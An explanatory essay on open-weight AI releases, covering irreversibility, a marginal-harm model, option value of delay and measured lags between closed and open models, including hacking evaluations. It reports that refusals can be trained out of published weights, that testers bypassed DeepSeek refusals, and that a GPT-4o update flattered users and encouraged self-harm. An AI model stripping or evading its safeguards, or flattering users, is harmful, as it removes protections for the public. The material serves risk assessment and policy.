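# How permanent is the release of an AI model? Obsolescence, defence and the lag between closed and open models

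## What becomes permanent when a model's weights are published?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an artificial intelligence (AI) model in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta has released its Llama models this way. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done the same with R1 and Qwen, as did OpenAI in August 2025 with two models named gpt-oss. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. People disagree about how much this matters. A released model might help criminals for as long as copies of it exist, or it might lose its importance within months as better models appear and defenders repair the weaknesses it could exploit.

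### Weights and who holds them

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, does arithmetic on them using a very large set of other numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. The weights store whatever the model has learned, from French grammar to how to find a bug in a program.

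Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The weights are ordinary computer files, so copying them costs almost nothing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that loading Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision. A consumer hard drive can hold that much.

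The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file on servers it controls, and users send in requests and receive answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use, through Midjourney, which people use through an application, to Anthropic's Claude 4, which other companies' software can call directly. OpenAI also let customers train GPT-5 on their own data, but kept the weights. With Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1, users get the weights file itself. (Many people loosely call these models "open source", though most such developers hold back the training data and code.) For permanence, the important difference is between the GPT-5 and Llama 4 arrangements, because releasing the weights puts a copy outside the developer's control.

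### What the developer gives up

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), while objecting to the order. A similar order about Llama 4, an open-weight model, could have reached only Meta's servers and the large download sites.

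Microsoft tried to withdraw an open model, but outsiders still distribute it. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of synthetic conversation between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code because, according to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It also deleted the weights of the largest version from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but somebody had uploaded a copy the day before. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror run by outsiders and also hosted on Hugging Face, offers that 17.6-gigabyte copy along with the code, which volunteers had restored. Microsoft's licence allows this.

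The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says takedowns are a significant barrier to casual misusers, while motivated people find a copy elsewhere. In the VibeVoice case, even a casual user has to do little more than search for a copy.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses more than the power to withdraw it. A developer that hosts a model can also watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, close accounts and improve the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes each of these powers as lost "with respect to that copy" once somebody downloads the weights. A developer that also sells access to the published model can still police its own service, but it cannot control a copy on someone else's machine, because requests to that copy never pass through the developer's servers and there is no account to ban.

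Developers of open-weight models can learn little about how people use them and cannot trace a given misuse to its source. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) links this lack of traceability to greater difficulty in both preventing harm and remedying it afterwards. Because nobody can see most of what people do with an open-weight model, an absence of reported misuse is weaker evidence that the model is not being misused than it would be for a closed one.

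The host of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Anyone exploiting the fault has good reason to keep using the old version. Products built on the faulty version also keep the fault until the businesses that made them replace it.

Permanence also has benefits. Kapoor and colleagues, in a 2024 list that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats, gave open models five distinctive properties. Three are reasons people want such models: broader access, more room to customise, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The other two are that nobody can rescind access and nobody can monitor use. It is hard to separate the first three from these two. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,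 published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar point. It lists as a benefit that providers cannot change or retire a model once it is in use.

### Safeguards that travel with the file

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm. Some are outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Others are in the weights. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, which is further training after the main run that can add skills or change behaviour.

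Closed models' safeguards also fail. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that probably no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. But a developer that hosts its own model has a chance to detect a jailbreak, strengthen its filters and close the user's account.

A developer can publish filters alongside a model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them off. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with more training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of any model, given enough data and effort, so a developer can only make the removal laborious. They point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to remove refusals.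 Making removal laborious also protects less than it seems to, because only one person has to do the work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a single altered copy can reach a large number of users.

When AISI measured the hacking skills of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards mostly did not interfere. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past those refusals with little difficulty.

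The most promising exception is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since a model cannot reveal what it never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering was ten times more effective at resisting harmful retraining than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. The wider evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological dangers, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it did not work. They leave open whether it could ever work for hacking, where finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix.

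It is therefore prudent to judge a release by what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Some developers now test this. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that before publishing its Inkling models, the company trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and examined those versions. OpenAI ran a comparable test on gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

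### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call a release irreversible may mean that nobody can recall the copies, that people who would otherwise lack a capability will go on having it, or that nobody can undo the damage done with the model. People arguing about open weights often wrongly assume that if the copies are permanent, the access and the harm must be too.

GPT-2 shows that copies of a model can be permanent even if access to it is not. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI, worried about misuse of this text generator, published it in stages in 2019, starting with smaller versions, so that it could study the risks between steps. The worry had some basis, as researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI published the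 largest version that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that determined people could build such models without its help.

Anyone can still download *GPT-2* from Hugging Face, but hardly anyone depends on that copy for what it can do. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy needed only about three hours and $73 to train a model that beat it on a combined score from 22 tests, according to a note that Willison (2026) reproduced. Deleting every copy of GPT-2 would therefore take no useful capability away from a propagandist.

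A released model can do lasting harm even if it is dangerous for only a few months, as an episode with a closed model illustrates. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. The faulty version had never left the company's servers, so the rollback ended access to it and left no copies in circulation. But the rollback could not undo any harm that users had already done to themselves because of the model's responses.

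Permanent access is the hardest of the three to establish, because having a model's file is not enough to use it. Solaiman and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, distinguish a model's being available from its being accessible, which takes hardware, money and skill. They estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced precision, cost at least $200,000, which would limit private use of the largest models to well-funded groups. Renting is far cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices, compared with about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6. But a host that rents out access can monitor how the model is used and refuse service. The number of people who can use a released model therefore depends on prices, equipment and skill, all of which can change while the file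 stays the same.

In the July analysis AISI concluded that publishing the weights of highly cyber-capable models creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". As set out above, people can remove the safeguards, pass the copies on, and run them on private systems where nobody can monitor them. This means the copies can't be recalled, but it doesn't by itself show how large the risk will be in two years' time. AISI has some grounds for calling the risk persistent, because a model's abilities don't wear out. A model that can break into a certain kind of system today can do so for as long as the weakness is there. Yet AISI also treats the delay before open-weight models match the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached, as time in which defenders can prepare. It put that delay at four to seven months for hacking skills. If preparation lowers the danger before a release,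 it can presumably go on lowering it afterwards, at least where there is something to repair.

One reply to AISI's warning is that an old model matters little once better ones are widely available. Thinking Machines made a similar argument about Inkling. The company accepted that release is irreversible and that refusals offer no durable protection, but judged that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous fields. A developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but four outside organisations also tested the models and found no meaningful increase in danger. By the same reasoning, even a model that was the strongest of its day matters little a year later, because attackers will choose something newer and the old model will be obsolete, as GPT-2 is now.

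That reasoning holds only if the better models are open as well. People whom a developer would detect and ban can't rely on its closed model, however good it is, so the old release stays useful to them until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Even then, the danger may be as great as before, although it no longer depends on the first release. A hospital whose network a released model can penetrate is no safer because five other models can do it too. GPT-2's obsolescence is comforting mainly because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

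Nobody seriously disputes that copies of published weights last, and some harms clearly last too. The disagreement is over how long a release gives people access to a dangerous capability that they would not otherwise have.

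## How much harm does one release add if similar models follow?

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can write working exploits, and a rival would have published an equally capable open model four months later. People may do harm with the first model for years, but after the fourth month they could have done the same harm with the rival's. The harm added by the first release is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

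### A simple model of added harm

Let h be the harm per month that people do once a dangerous capability is openly available, measured in units such as dollars stolen or days of hospital care lost. As defenders adapt by patching software, training staff or changing procedures, the monthly harm falls exponentially at a rate of d per month. After t months, it is h × e^(−dt). Let L be the replacement time, the number of months until another developer would have published an equally capable open model.

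Assume for now that defenders start adapting on the same day in both worlds, perhaps because a closed model has already shown them what is coming. With the release, the monthly harm added up over all future time comes to h/d. Without it, the harm starts only in month L. By then adaptation has cut the rate to h × e^(−dL), so the total is (h/d) × e^(−dL). The release therefore adds:

(h/d)(1 − e^(−dL))

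The release adds only the harm done in the first L months. After that, attackers would have an equally capable model with or without the release, so the harm is the same either way. If defenders can't adapt at all, the rate of harm stays at h and the release adds hL.

If h is 10 units a month and adaptation halves the monthly harm every six months, d is about 0.116. If an equal model would have come after four months, the release adds about 32 units, or 40 without adaptation. If no equal model ever follows, the release adds about 87 units with adaptation, and without adaptation the total grows without limit.

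| Replacement time | Harm halves every 6 months | Harm halves every 24 months | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 year | 65 | 101 | 120 |
| 2 years | 81 | 173 | 240 |
| No equal model ever | 87 | 346 | No limit |

When the replacement time L is four months, the speed at which defenders adapt hardly affects the added harm. The argument that a release merely brings harm forward by a few months depends on a short L and very little on what defenders do. When L is long, the added harm depends almost entirely on whether defenders can adapt.

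L also differs from the lag between closed and open models, because an open model could match a closed one quickly and then go unmatched by other open models for years.

Nobody knows L on the day of release, and using only the most likely value can understate the expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an equal model appears in four months and a 10% chance that none appears for ten years. If harm halves every six months, the release adds about 37 units of harm on average, compared with 32 if the four-month lag were certain. With no adaptation, it adds 156 units on average instead of 40, and the ten-year case accounts for 120 of the 156.

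The hardest number to estimate is h. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk of an attack without language models, then estimates what the models add to that baseline. The result has to be an amount of harm rather than a percentage because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

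### If defenders wait for the release

The argument so far assumes that defenders use the four months before the rival's model comes out to prepare, but they often may not. A company with a limited security budget has little reason to spend it on defending against an attack that nobody can yet carry out.

If defenders start preparing only once the capability is openly available, they are as unprepared for a later release as for an earlier one. Waiting postpones the harm, but the total is 87 units either way. By month four, the early release has caused 32 units and the later one none. The gap narrows to 13 units by month 12 and to three by month 24.

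Reality presumably lies somewhere between these cases. If defenders adapt at half speed before open availability and full speed after it, the early release adds 18 units. If they instead adapt at double speed while attackers still lack access, it adds 52 units, more than the 40 it would add if nobody could adapt at all. The figure is higher because early release removes a period in which defenders had the capability and attackers did not.

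Anthropic tried to create such a period when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build exploits on its own, to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number doesn't show how much safer anyone became, because vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found.

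### A small chance of a permanent loss

Adding up monthly harm makes sense for fraud or ransomware, where there are many incidents and victims mostly recover. It works less well for a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, where it is better to estimate how much the release raises the probability of such an event.

Suppose an openly available capability carries a constant 0.1% chance each month that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe, and defenders cannot reduce that chance. A release that makes the capability available four months earlier adds four months of exposure, or about 0.4 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the release adds about 4,000 expected deaths.

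When the harm is ordinary, an early release can let defenders who would have learned only from real attacks start learning sooner, but they cannot recover from a permanent loss. If a vaccine or other remedy ends the danger on a fixed date, releasing the model four months earlier adds four months of exposure. Even a few months' acceleration can therefore be a serious objection to a release.

### Marginal risk

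Researchers call the difference that a model makes its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extra risk from misuse of open models compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model's ability to give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen doesn't show that it adds risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

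Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk. The last two steps are to ask how easily defenders could respond and to state the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had made society less safe, but added that this did not make the studies wrong.

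They worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because hackers already had free tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images, but open image models let people with little skill target a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone. Better safeguards in future models would not change the ones already released.

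In their February 2024 judgement on software flaws, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That is much harder to assume after Mythos Preview. The framework still holds, because using it involves writing down assumptions like this one.

Two of the steps match parts of the formula: the evidence that open models add risk bears on h, and the ease of defence bears on d. The steps mostly leave out L, which depends on what other developers will do next. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines, but they usually compare a model with technology that already exists. A model far ahead of every open rival at release can therefore have a high marginal risk by their usual measure, even if a rival matches it within weeks.

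### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made a detailed comparison of this kind before publishing gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the larger model to reach its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking. For biology, "High" means giving novices real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology.

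For the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own methods, and rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string.

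They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below "High".

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but much of its advantage came from web browsing. Without browsing, some existing open model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

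The extra training barely helped with hacking. The altered model scored below o3 throughout, and in simulated networks every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Many of the altered model's failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

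They concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI published the model. The comparison with other open models tested whether L in the formula was already close to zero.

The comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the testers did not give the rival models the same malicious training. Those models' worst-case abilities were likely higher than their scores. The measurement of gpt-oss's own abilities is less certain than the comparison, because the hacking exercises included no real zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maintainers), the tools were basic, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A more inventive attacker might have got more out of the model.

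Equal scores don't prove that a release adds no harm. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a related argument, that a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, they say, this holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to a second open model. One that is famous, easy to run or good at a different part of the job could add harm even if it scores no higher than the first. Thinking Machines called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ease of access and customisation, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

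### Many small steps

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. If developers published a new open model every two months, each able to do 5% more harm than the last, every developer would compare its model with the one before and correctly find that it added only a little harm. After three years and 18 releases, the monthly harm would have risen from 10 units to 24, though no developer had decided on an increase that large.

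The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, acknowledged this problem in June 2025, calling it "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparing a new frontier model with every other available model, because poorly safeguarded models that can do significant harm are already widespread. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison for resting on "a moving target". Within weeks, they note, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. That supports the complaint about standards, but it is also evidence that gpt-oss's replacement time was short.

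Using L makes the problem worse, because a developer can then justify a release by pointing to models that don't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Suppose four developers are about to publish equivalent models, one month apart, which would cause 10 units of harm a month, and defenders can't adapt. The first release adds 10 units, because the second is only a month behind, and the other three add nothing. Each figure is correct, but together they account for only 10 of the 120 units the developers would have prevented if all four had waited a year.

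Williams and colleagues make a legal comparison. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own failure to protect him made no difference. Some courts would hold all of them liable anyway.

The usual reply is to report both the risk this release adds to what people already have or soon will have and the total risk measured from a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Wallace and colleagues also say that developers of open models should consider absolute risk, because a series of releases, each a small advance, could push the frontier to dangerous levels. In the catastrophe example, ten years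 of open availability carries about an 11% chance of disaster, and the four-month head start accounts for less than half a percentage point of that. Both figures are correct, but a government deciding whether to act would need the larger one.

The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. This is a fair point, though it comes from an interested party. If one developer keeps its model closed because the total risk is too high, but an equally capable open model is already available, criminals use that model instead and the total risk hardly changes.

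So the objection shows that even if each developer honestly estimates that its own release adds little harm, developers acting separately can produce an outcome none of them would have chosen. It doesn't show that the formula understates what a particular release adds. Only a rule that binds several developers can prevent such an outcome, and the right baseline for judging that rule is a world in which they all withhold their models.

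### What waiting is worth

The formula compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, but a developer can also wait. Waiting has a value of its own because published weights can't be taken back, while a developer that keeps them private in March can still publish them in July.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this asymmetry sometimes justifies delaying an irreversible choice when the decision-maker expects to learn more, even if waiting means giving up some benefits. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. It proves that planners who replace each uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. They leave out the value of being able to decide later with better information, which economists call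 option value.

Suppose publishing a model would do 100 units of good on balance if the model is safe and 300 units of harm if it is dangerous, with a one in five chance that it is dangerous. The average outcome is a gain of 20, so a developer that had to decide today should publish. Now suppose the developer can wait four months, which reduces the release's effects, good or bad, by a tenth. If tests in those months show for certain whether the model is safe, the developer publishes only a safe one, and the average gain rises to 72. If the tests reveal nothing, waiting lowers the gain from 20 to 18.

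Waiting is therefore valuable because of the information it brings, not because of caution as such. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a business should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open can sometimes fail, but holds if information is worth more to people who have more freedom to act on it. That seems a safe assumption for open weights, because a bad test result in May can stop a release planned for July but can't undo one made in March.

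The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For catastrophic risks, he proposes a separate principle that calls for special precautions against the worst case. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) explains that the word can mean the loss of flexibility or the loss of something unique. Publishing weights always reduces the developer's flexibility. Whether it also leads to the loss of something unique depends on what the model can do, and for most models so far it probably hasn't.

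AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to waiting as a default. It argues that restrictions should be a last resort and need confident evidence, and that uncertain rules already burden open developers more than closed ones. Option value shows why demanding confident evidence before any delay can be a mistake, since the reason to delay is often that such evidence is on its way. But it doesn't settle the question, because the four months of research and business that people would have done with the model are also lost for good. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model.

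The sums for the made-up release change again if a rival will publish an equal open model in month four whatever happens. The first release then matters for only four months, so it does 10 units of good or 30 of harm. People who expect a short replacement time often forget that it reduces the benefit as well as the harm. Publishing at once is worth 2 units on average. Waiting one month for a decisive test is worth 6, while waiting the full four months is worth nothing because the rival's model will be out by then.

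A short delay can therefore be worthwhile even in a race, if the evidence arrives well before the rival's model. Developers can also reduce what users lose from the delay by offering the model through their own servers first, which gives users much of the benefit and defenders time to work. Thinking Machines favours such staged releases, as do Casper and colleagues. Without tests, monitored access or defensive work during the delay, the developer is back in the case where waiting lowered the gain from 20 to 18.

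## How long do open models take to match closed ones?

The four-month replacement time used above was only an example. Nobody can measure the real figure directly, because that would mean rerunning history without a particular release. Researchers have instead estimated the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers tested and how they counted.

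### Measuring a lag

To measure the lag, a researcher counts the days between an open model and the first closed model that scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over time. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

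By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, increasing by one day every day because no stronger open model had appeared. The lag drops when a new leading open model comes out and then climbs until the next one, so measurements taken only on those release days show it at its lowest. Raschka's other release-day figures are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026.

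The lag differs from the gap in score on a given day. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a closed model scoring 400 had come out the next day, the score gap would have grown to 63 points. The lag would still have been about three months, because the new model wouldn't have changed when a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337.

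Both measures show how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. A government worried about Fable 5.2 wants to know when an open model will match it, and nobody can measure that until it happens. If open models are falling further behind, matching it will take longer than the past lag suggests.

### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best score by any model with the best score by an open model over the period since January 2023. Open models took an average of 3.5 months to match the best score, which Epoch AI reported as "around 3", with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. They trailed by an average of seven points on the index, with an interval of 0 to 14.

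The lag varied widely over the periods those averages cover. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, but Epoch AI counted the two as level because the difference was not statistically significant. The gap closed in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

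In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag again with a different method and got four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it re-estimated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the frontier in at least 5% of those runs.

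That standard is generous, because an open model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average score gap was eight points (interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the two estimates used different methods and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

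In 2026, independent researchers measured how long open models took to match closed ones on 17 benchmarks. On each benchmark they set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. This gave them about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. In both groups the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. Some of the scores, particularly the older ones, came from the models' own developers, and several of the "private" benchmarks were not entirely private.

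In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis reach the opposite conclusion about the trend, that the catch-up time halves with each era of models. They argue that a benchmark is useful only for the generation of models it was designed to compare, so they divide recent history into three eras and choose new tests for each. In the second era, which began when OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to close the initial gap. In the third, which they date from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in 4.8 months.

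Both trends could be real, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the frontier has usually moved on. But their finding that the catch-up time halved depends on three eras and on starting the last one with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks later, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

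DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. Raschka's figure of 130 days runs from OpenAI's preview of o1, its first reasoning model, to R1's release. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind, and open models caught up only when DeepSeek updated it in May 2025. The lag was therefore a little over four months by Raschka's count and about eight and a half months on Cloutier and colleagues' tests.

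### Estimates of hacking skill

General indexes mix mathematics, science questions and office work with the abilities that make a release dangerous. Three organisations have measured the lag in hacking separately.

AISI based its July 2026 figure of four to seven months on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in fields such as cryptography, web attacks and working out what a program does from its compiled code. Eighteen were easy enough for a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight would normally take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which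 were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the second kind of test, AISI built simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking.

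So open models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI could not tell whether they lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. It also gave the simulated networks less weight because it had only a few. Even with both kinds of test included, the lag was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

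AISI warned in July that this did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December it had a partial answer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. They performed about equally, though neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

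The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2 with a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. It assumes that every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of completing the task is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. If one model succeeds at a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger succeeds about 91% of the time.

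CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its overall scale. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking ability it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. The hacking result agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

The scores on individual tests vary far more than those two summaries suggest. These are percentages from CAISI's assessment:

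| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
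| Building exploits for a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

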